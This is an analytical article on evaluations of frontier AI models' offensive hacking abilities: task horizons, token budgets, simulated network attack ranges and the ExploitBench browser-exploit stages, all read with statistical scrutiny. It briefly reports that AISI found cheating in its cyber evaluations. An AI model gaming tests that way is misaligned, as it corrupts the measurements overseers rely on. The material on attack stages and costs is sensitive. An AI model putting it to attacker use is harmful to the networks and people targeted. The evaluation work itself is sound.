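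The studies agree much more closely on how fast the horizon grew than on how long it was at any given time. In June 2025, Sean Peters estimated the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes, with a doubling time of roughly 5 months, as he recalls in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025). AISI's figure for mid-2025 was over an hour. Peters had taken many task lengths from competitions, using the time of the first team to solve each puzzle. In the comments on *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), he agreed that this could be a major reason his horizons were so low. His later work, described in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, led to the founding of Lyptus and the study with ten experts.

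Estimates of growth rates can agree even when estimates of levels don't. If every task really takes twice as long as the researchers think, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects only the longest tasks is more serious because it distorts the growth rate, changing the newest models' horizons but not the older ones'. AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks, so its estimates are most prone to error there.

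### Two models beyond the trend, and a larger budget

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

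Six tasks are too few to estimate the 80% horizon precisely. Suppose a model reliably solves some share of all possible eight-hour hacking tasks and always fails the rest. If that share were 61%, the model would still pass six randomly chosen tasks about 5% of the time, and at 80% it would pass them about 26% of the time. A perfect result on six tasks is therefore compatible with an 80% horizon of around eight hours or one several times as long.

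In July 2026, AISI estimated that the task-length trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the smaller budget was still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one. The larger budget also raised the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, because it is longer than any task AISI had reported in the suite. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of the doubling time.

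The token budget changes the trend as well as the level because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, and millions on a task that takes an hour. A fixed cap therefore stops runs on the longest tasks first, which lowers the measured results of newer models the most because they are the ones able to finish such tasks. Similarly, Lyptus found that raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the trend would take ten months to produce the same increase.

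### From unsolved to solved

Performance on the hardest tasks improved less smoothly than average performance. No model could complete any of AISI's expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. AISI gave the model up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so a larger token budget may account for part of the rise.

Irregular saw an even faster change on its own Atomic Tasks. Experts design them to test single skills, and Irregular keeps them secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports steady improvement on the easy and medium tasks over 18 months. On the hard ones, the best models scored close to zero until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. The skills needed for the hard tasks include combining several flaws, analysing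 undocumented ways that programs communicate, and reasoning about unfamiliar cryptography.

A steadily growing horizon would not normally produce such a quick rise. The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons, a factor of 4 to 6, implies a β of about 0.5 to 0.7. With those values, the horizon must double five or six times for success on a group of tasks to rise from 5% to 60%. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would take about two years or more, but success on Irregular's hard tasks rose that much in around half a year.

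One possible reason is that models gained an important new ability in 2025. But the hard tasks may also be similar in difficulty, so that models would become able to solve them all at about the same time. The hard tasks also require many steps. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, an improvement from 74% to 95% per step raises success on the whole task from 5% to 60%. Irregular credits a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Its graph averages over different models with different scaffolds, so it can't separate these causes. The result is good evidence that success on hard tasks can rise suddenly, but weaker evidence that the lack of a single ability was holding models back. It is even weaker evidence that this ability was combining flaws, because the tasks mix several demands.

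### What an average can hide

A fitted exponential curve is smooth even when the underlying results are uneven. Suppose six of AISI's 96 tasks required combining several flaws, and a new model went from never solving them to always doing so. The average would rise by about 6 points, which would look like ordinary progress. Losses on other tasks could hide even that gain, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Evaluators looking for a decisive ability would need to publish results by type of task, and preferably for each task.

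Equal steps on the graph may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each software task from the results of all 26 models, then compared it with the time people needed. Difficulty rose with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no reason why the same relation should hold for tasks longer than those in the data. If hacking has a similar flat stretch beyond 12 hours, a small gain in skill could lengthen the horizon from days to weeks. If it has a steep stretch, the horizon could stall while skill continued to improve.

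The results for Mythos Preview suggest that task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty in hacking too. The model passed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the small token budget, but failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks with the large one. AISI had tested a slightly older version on the expert tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Any remaining gap would mean that the model still failed several tasks shorter than eight hours, more likely because it lacked a specific skill than because it couldn't persist through long tasks.

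A recorded success may not reflect hacking skill. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Any cheating that evaluators missed would inflate the scores.

### When tests stop separating models

As a test approaches saturation, a one-point gain in score can reflect a larger gain in ability than a ten-point gain did earlier. On tasks of equal length, with a β of 0.6, a model must lengthen its horizon by about two thirds of a doubling to go from 50% to 60%, and by more than a full doubling to go from 98% to 99%. But on AISI's full suite, with five attempts at each task, one percentage point is about five successful attempts, so a one-point difference could also be luck.

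On Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models remained below 25% until the end of 2024. By June 2026, Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a dispute that saturation helped to cause. After the release of Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many cyber benchmarks. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used the stronger version released in April, but on tests where both models were already close to the maximum score. The April version was clearly ahead on harder tests that came out later. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into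 one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but models that looked nearly equal on the old tests were probably several months of progress apart.

The usual remedy is to write harder tasks, but AISI's suite shows one difficulty with this. Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. The cap allows AISI to continue the series, but the series then partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. That efficiency matters much less to a government than to an attacker with little money.

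Even an unsaturated set of isolated tasks would not test how well a model combines skills. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex, the model with a horizon of up to 10.5 hours in Lyptus's study, did well on single tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer operations. AISI found a smaller gap between isolated tasks and longer operations for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released four months earlier, in all four tiers of isolated tasks. On The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5, although AISI regards its few ranges as weaker evidence than its many isolated tasks.

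Ranges can also still distinguish between the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest range, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

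## Attacks on simulated company networks

AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a long attack across several machines, which isolated hacking tasks don't test. The first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, are small networks with weak defences. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, so neither range tests whether a model could get in from outside.

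The goal in The Last Ones is to steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's runs, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. A long run produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software around the model condenses the earlier record, which gives the model some help remembering what it has tried. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, and its target is an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

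### What more tokens buy

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Progress also rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the model.

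A 59% increase on 9.8 steps gives 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens. Using ten times as many tokens therefore added about six steps. New models had added eight steps at a fixed token budget over 18 months, so the larger budget added about as many steps as a little over a year of progress at that pace.

An attacker can therefore cross a threshold by spending more on the same model. Even Mythos Preview, which finished some of its runs, was still improving near the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget.

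A larger token budget is most likely to turn failure into success for a model that already gets through most of the attack, and it helps much less when a model is far from finishing. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining about six steps for each tenfold increase in tokens, it would need between 40 and 60 billion tokens per run to average all 32 steps, and nobody knows whether the trend holds that far. A first complete run would take fewer tokens, because runs vary a good deal, and the best one in the study reached 22 steps. AISI also found that recent models gain disproportionately from extra tokens, so better models and bigger budgets reinforce each other.

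### From 16 steps to a finished attack

Opus 4.6 had ten runs at 100 million tokens and never completed the range. Mythos Preview, the first model to solve it, also had ten runs. It completed three and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Those seven got only slightly further, on average, than the runs by Opus 4.6.

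In May 2026, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in the model's development). It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that capability can jump notably without a new model release. A company that tests a model once and then continues to train it could therefore miss such a jump.

Cooling Tower had looked much harder. In the study of seven models, the most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish the range either, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the sections involving ordinary computer systems. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

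This is the closest to a gate of any result from AISI's two early ranges, because the older version may already have had the skills for the later steps. But the newer checkpoint may also have improved at the industrial steps. To test whether the older version had those skills, AISI would have to start it past the point where it got stuck.

### What ten runs can establish

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate well below or above 30%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Its lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes in ten would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

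| Range | Model | Runs finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

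The difference between Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 0 of 10 runs, and the first version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10, is not statistically clear. If the two models were equally good and three of their twenty runs succeeded, all three successes would belong to the same model about 21% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure, calculated here with Fisher's exact test, to be below 5%. It is 37% for the improvement from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Only the difference between Opus 4.6 and the newer version, 0 of 10 against 6 of 10, is clear, at about 1%.

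None of this casts doubt on the claim that Mythos Preview can finish The Last Ones. One complete run is enough to establish that. The doubtful part is the claim that Opus 4.6 can't. For a model that fails all of *n* runs, the upper limit of the interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

so it takes 72 failures in a row to bring the limit below 5%. AISI gave four older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five runs each at 100 million tokens. None of them finished, but zero successes in five are compatible with a true rate as high as 52%.

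The average number of steps completed gives more information than the completion rate, which treats a run that ends at step 2 the same as one that ends at step 31. The older models' step averages were low enough to make a true completion rate near 50% very unlikely, even if the interval allows one. Doubling the number of runs to 20 per model would also have helped. At the same success rates, Fisher's test comparing 0% with 30% would have given a p-value of about 0.02.

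More runs on one network can't show how a model would do on other networks, though. If a model is good at exploiting the weaknesses AISI put into The Last Ones, it will have that advantage on every run. The intervals also assume that runs don't influence each other. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress a different model had made against the same target, which saved it time and money. Evaluators who don't fully restore a range between runs could credit a model with another model's work.

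### How well the chain formula fits

The formula in the theory section assumed that each step succeeds with the same probability *p*. If the first failure also ends the run, a model completes on average

p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

of the *n* steps. The reported averages can therefore be turned into a success rate per step, and that rate into a prediction of how often each model should finish.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, first version |
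|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Success rate per step that gives this average | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Predicted completion rate | 22% | 46% |
| Actual completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Predicted average steps in failed runs | 12 | 13 |
| Actual average steps in failed runs | 16 | about 18 |

Both models finished less often than the formula predicts, but their failed runs got further than it predicts. The low completion counts could be bad luck. A model that finishes 22% of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 9% of cases, and one that finishes 46% of the time would succeed three or fewer times in ten in about 25%. But the failed runs also suggest that the later steps are harder, and AISI's time estimates give good reason to think so. AISI equated the best run in its study of seven models, which completed 22 of the 32 steps, to about 6 of the 14 hours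 an expert would need. The remaining ten steps would then take an expert 8 hours, or 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes each for the first 22.

The token limit might produce the same pattern. Mythos Preview was still improving near the limit, so some of its unfinished runs may have been cut short while making progress. The formula would wrongly count these as failures at a step.

Most of Mythos Preview's runs ended about where Opus 4.6's did, while three completed the whole attack. A gate could produce this pattern, but the formula predicts nearly the same one without a gate. When *p* rises from 95.3% to 97.6%, the average failed run gets only one or two steps further, and most of the improvement comes from runs that no longer fail. To detect a gate, evaluators need to know the step at which each run ended.

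The designer of a range also decides what counts as a step. A completion rate of 30% on The Last Ones implies a success rate of 96% per step if the attack is divided into 32 steps, but 87% per stage if it is divided into nine milestones. For the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives 98% per step on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower, mostly because each of the seven steps AISI defined for Cooling Tower involves more work. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same range, but comparisons between ranges are misleading.

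Converting the results into a time horizon has similar problems. AISI's April announcement estimated that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, while AISI's study of seven models estimated 14. Under Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, 3 successes in 10 imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours on the shorter estimate and 11.5 on the longer one. The small number of runs creates far more uncertainty than this disagreement. With the 95% interval included, the horizon could be anywhere from under 4 hours to more than 30.

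The formula is more useful for explaining why completed attacks give little warning. On The Last Ones, average progress rose for a year and a half before any model finished. The averages of 1.7 and 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens correspond to success rates per step of about 63% and 91%, yet the predicted completion rate rose only from practically zero to 5%. Going from 96.3% to 98.4% per step would then double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Anyone who tracked only completed attacks would have seen no progress until April 2026 and a rapid rise afterwards.

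### Zero Energy: a hardened network

AISI planted weaknesses in both early ranges, so there was always a route to the goal. Zero Energy, which AISI announced on 1 December 2026, has no planted route, so a model has to find weaknesses that the designers did not intend. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it and worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and follows many standard defensive practices.

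| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a fault in AISI's infrastructure. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

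These results are statistically much stronger than those from The Last Ones. Twelve successes in twelve attempts give an interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate, and eleven in eleven give 72% to 100%. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is clear even if that model had very few attempts. Two failures against twelve successes would give a p-value of about 1% on Fisher's test.

Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper. Based on the median figures, both models cost about $10 or $11 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. An institute that recorded only whether a model solved the range would have seen no progress between them, but the lower price would matter to a criminal. At $168 per attempt, the hypothetical attacker from the theory section, for whom a success is worth $50,000, breaks even if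 about one attempt in 300 succeeds. This calculation excludes the cost of first getting into the network and of turning stolen access into money.

### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI treats the runs as attacks by an intruder who already has a foothold. All 23 successful runs shared this advantage, so repeating the runs does not correct for it. AISI will test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

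A test by the consultancy Booz Allen suggests that the starting point can make a large difference. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, four of the 18 models Booz Allen tested took full control of a network when they started with a stolen employee credential, but only Claude Mythos did so without any credentials. An intermediate start like the one in Zero Energy is probably between these two in difficulty, but Booz Allen's results don't show where.

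Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team to watch for intruders or remove them. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the test therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection, maintain access or do real damage on a live network. A median solve time of 15 hours would give an alert team a long time to react. The range is also smaller than most company networks, which makes it easier to search, but it has no cloud systems or real users, so many of the usual ways in are missing.

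AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which was the right choice for measuring what the models can do, but an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate for single requests does not show how often the safeguards would stop a whole attack, because a long attack involves many requests and a user can try again after a refusal.

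The test could also have understated the models' abilities because they had no internet access, and AISI describes its findings as a lower bound. The NCSC, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of basic security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection protects a company only if someone responds in time.

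### A new ability or a steep curve?

On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in one generation. AISI's description of how they succeeded suggests that this change was discrete. Both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before, and it says the results support OpenAI's decision to place both models in its highest category of cyber risk.

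But models had little need to do research on the earlier ranges. If a network contains a planted route made of known kinds of weakness, a model that knows those weaknesses can solve it without discovering anything. So although nobody saw Mythos Preview do original research on The Last Ones, that is weak evidence that it couldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison because it faced the same network. AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

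That qualification matters because a limit on time or tokens can make a slower model fail every time at a task that a faster model always completes. GPT-6 Astra typically took almost 43 hours. If a third model were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor that GPT-6 Astra is slower than GPT-6.2 Astra, it would need nearly five days, and an evaluator who stopped it earlier would record a complete failure.

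Results from other tests suggest a large but less dramatic improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, the company's test of longer operations, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of the scenarios. This rise was fast, but it included an intermediate stage that didn't appear in the Zero Energy results. However, CyScenarioBench averages over several scenarios, and an average can rise gradually even if each scenario goes abruptly from unsolved to solved.

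Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol was limited against hardened targets, weak at combining its skills into an operation, and less reliable on tasks that required coherent reasoning over a long time. The Zero Energy range requires competence in all three areas. GPT-6 Astra could have passed it because one weakness disappeared or because all three became somewhat milder. In the second case, the chain formula would produce a steep rise without any single decisive ability.

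On balance, a steep curve explains the counts well enough, and the reported research behaviour is the main reason to suspect something more. To decide between these explanations, evaluators would need to know where GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts stopped and what the model did at that point. AISI's harder range has no planned route, which makes it more like a real network but also makes partial progress harder to define. Evaluators therefore have fewer natural points at which to see a weaker model catching up.

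AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, and AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. No government body had better data on earlier models' progress, but those data came from different ranges, and AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Step averages can help predict a first success on a range where older models have already made partial progress, but they are much less useful for a range that no model has tried.

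### An independent check from Fudan University

AISI does not release its ranges, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) is an open alternative from researchers at Fudan University in China. It splits an attack into two parts and scores them separately. In one, a system has to break into web applications from outside, and its score is how many of 110 flaws in 15 real applications it can exploit. In the other, it starts with an entry point and has to spread through one of eight company-like networks, which contain 156 machines in total. Automatic checks confirm each success from evidence on the target, and the software resets the network between runs.

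GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The same model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The two network success rates are not equivalent, because AISI counted complete attacks on one network, while Liu and colleagues counted tasks across eight. Both show that GPT-5.5 had substantial ability to move through a network but did not succeed reliably.

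The web result covers breaking in from outside, which AISI's ranges leave out because they give the model access at the start. The 16.1% score may exaggerate how much harder this was for GPT-5.5 than any later step, because an intruder doesn't need to exploit every flaw. The applications have about seven flaws each, and if GPT-5.5 had an independent 16.1% chance of exploiting each one, it would exploit at least one in 72% of applications. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the easier applications, and not every flaw lets an intruder get any further.

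Liu and colleagues also ran something close to the test for gates described in the theory section, giving the systems increasingly specific hints. The fullest hints for the web tasks named the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each, while those for the network tasks included a map of the network and its known flaws. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks.

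The hints removed only about a fifth of the failures in each part, so finding a way to attack was evidently not the only obstacle. Systems also had difficulty with other abilities, including carrying out an attack once the weakness was known. Even with the hints, which a real attacker would seldom have, the best system failed to solve more than half of the network tasks. Liu and colleagues observed failures in multi-step attacks and unstable results between runs, much as AISI had with Mythos Preview.

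These results are from June, and both Astra models are considerably stronger than GPT-5.5, so the pattern of failures may have changed since then. A ranking can also change without any new model. In Booz Allen's test, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 on its own, but the ranking no longer held when the consultancy paired it with inexpensive additional software.

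## Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws

If a single ability limits AI models, the most likely candidate is turning a flaw into a working exploit, especially when an attack requires combining several flaws. AISI's ranges can't isolate this ability because they test many others at once. Since May 2026, other tests have measured it more directly.

### Why partial success is worth so little

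Software makers assume that their programs contain flaws nobody has found, so they try to limit what an attacker can gain from any one flaw. They divide programs into compartments and give each as little access as possible. An attacker who takes over one compartment of a modern phone or browser usually can't read the owner's messages or files. Reading them takes a second flaw and sometimes a third, and the attacker must be able to exploit each with the access gained from the previous one.

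An attacker who lacks one of the flaws an attack needs may achieve nothing worse than a crash. A model that does most of the work is then hardly more useful to a novice than one that does none. An expert can do more with a partial result, by finishing the work, buying the missing piece, or waiting for a suitable flaw to turn up, but a patch may make the partial result useless first.

Failure matters less in developing an exploit than in attacking a live network. Attackers can work on their own copy of the software, where failed attempts use up time and tokens but don't set off alarms, and they can use the finished exploit against many victims. A success rate of one in fifty may be good enough for this, whereas an intruder who failed 49 times on a company's network would probably have been noticed.

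### How ExploitBench works

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Billions of people use this component, and its normal protections stay on during the test. The model receives a description of the flaw and the published fix, so the benchmark doesn't measure the ability to find flaws. The model then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action.

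The benchmark divides the work into 16 milestones in five stages. A model must reach the faulty code (2 milestones), trigger the flaw (3), gain limited control inside a protected area (4), extend that control beyond the area (5), and take over the program and run its own code (2). Software checks each milestone using random values, so a model can't pass by claiming success or repeating an old answer. An exploit that works only some of the time gets no credit.

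Epoch AI explains that the headline score is the average share of the 16 milestones that a model reaches. Nine of them come before the boundary of the protected area, so a model could score 56% without crossing it. A score of 50% could come from a model that fully exploits none of the flaws, or from one that fully exploits 43% of them and only reaches the faulty code in the rest.

Lee and Brumley also report how many flaws each model took to each stage in at least one of three runs. The table shows six of the nine models they tested. The other three never gained even limited control.

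| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Limited control | Crossed the boundary | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Running Mythos Preview three times on each flaw cost about $25,000 in total. That is an average of $204 per run, or about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. The same number of runs with GPT-5.5 cost about $6,300 and produced no full exploit.

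### A barrier at the boundary

The models available to the public gained limited control in 54 cases and crossed the boundary in 2 of them. Mythos Preview gained limited control in 35 cases, crossed the boundary in 21 of them, and went on to a full exploit in 18 of those 21. Its successes covered several kinds of flaw, while the other models did much better on one kind than on the rest. This is roughly what one would expect if Mythos Preview had gained a general ability the others lacked.

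The other models probably would not have succeeded with more turns, because they stopped with widely varying amounts of their budget left. But Mythos Preview's full exploits typically took 110 to 200 turns, so a limit of 100 would have prevented nearly all of them.

Lee and Brumley also tried prompting models during a run, for instance by reminding them to submit what they had. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13, but crossed the boundary on only 1 instead of 2. A model can therefore produce many more partial results without getting closer to a full exploit.

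However, Mythos Preview was also better than GPT-5.5 at the earlier stages. For each stage, the next table counts only the flaws that each model had brought to the previous stage. The last column compares the two models' odds (successes per failure).

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview's odds relative to GPT-5.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering the flaw | 27 of 41 | 37 of 41 | 5 times |
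| Gaining limited control | 13 of 27 | 35 of 37 | 19 times |
| Crossing the boundary | 2 of 13 | 21 of 35 | 8 times |

Mythos Preview's broad improvement looks more like a large rise in general skill than the addition of one missing ability. Its largest gain in odds came one stage before the boundary. If its only advantage were the ability to cross the boundary, the first two rows would show little difference. The figures are rough, since a few more successes or failures would change them considerably. They probably also understate the gain at the boundary, because Mythos Preview got that far with many flaws on which GPT-5.5 had already failed, and those are likely to be the harder ones.

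The boundary is better described as a bottleneck than as something a model either always or never crosses. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 reached every milestone except the last, and it completed the exploit when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding software. Mythos Preview failed to cross the boundary in 14 of 35 cases.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned release as an open-weight model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, and with the most capable American models. The table also includes the American models' score and GLM-5.2's lack of full exploits, which come from the assessment's charts as reported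 in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws fully exploited, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's score is equivalent to about five milestones per flaw, the number a model earns for reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2, a difference of a little more than one milestone per flaw. Neither model produced a full exploit.

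The assessment's 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's overall cyber capability is wider than those for the other models, because its estimate uses only ExploitBench while theirs use more tasks and cover more kinds of skill. The gap in full exploits is still clear. Zero successes on 41 flaws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, but two equally good models would produce a split as lopsided as 0 and 20 less than once in a million comparisons.

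For many attackers, the practical gap was smaller than the gap in these scores. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, although it couldn't complete any exploits on ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Such attacks don't require the skills it lacked for exploiting a heavily protected browser.

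Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, thinks that the public models in the ExploitBench study that get part of the way against such a hard target can probably already exploit less protected software fully. This is plausible, but ExploitBench has no easier targets to check this on.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models are closer to the frontier on broader tests than on the exploit tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar in overall ability to an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber ability, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to an American model from February 2026, a lag of about four months. AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on its own cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

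These estimates compare GLM-5.2 with models from before Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that the estimates don't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps. GLM-5.2 completed none of the full exploits, while the leading American models completed about half.

The Decoder offers a possible explanation for why Kimi K3's exploit results fell so far short of its strong general scores. An American official had accused Moonshot AI of training the model on the outputs of an Anthropic Claude model. Because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for offensive cyber help, those outputs would contain little about exploits. If this is right, Kimi K3's weakness is due more to its training data than to how hard it is to learn to exploit flaws, and a developer with better data could remove the weakness quickly.

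The gap did narrow quickly, but with a model from another company. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which is also open-weight. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it was strong at building complete exploits without human help. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but tests by Epoch AI support their finding.

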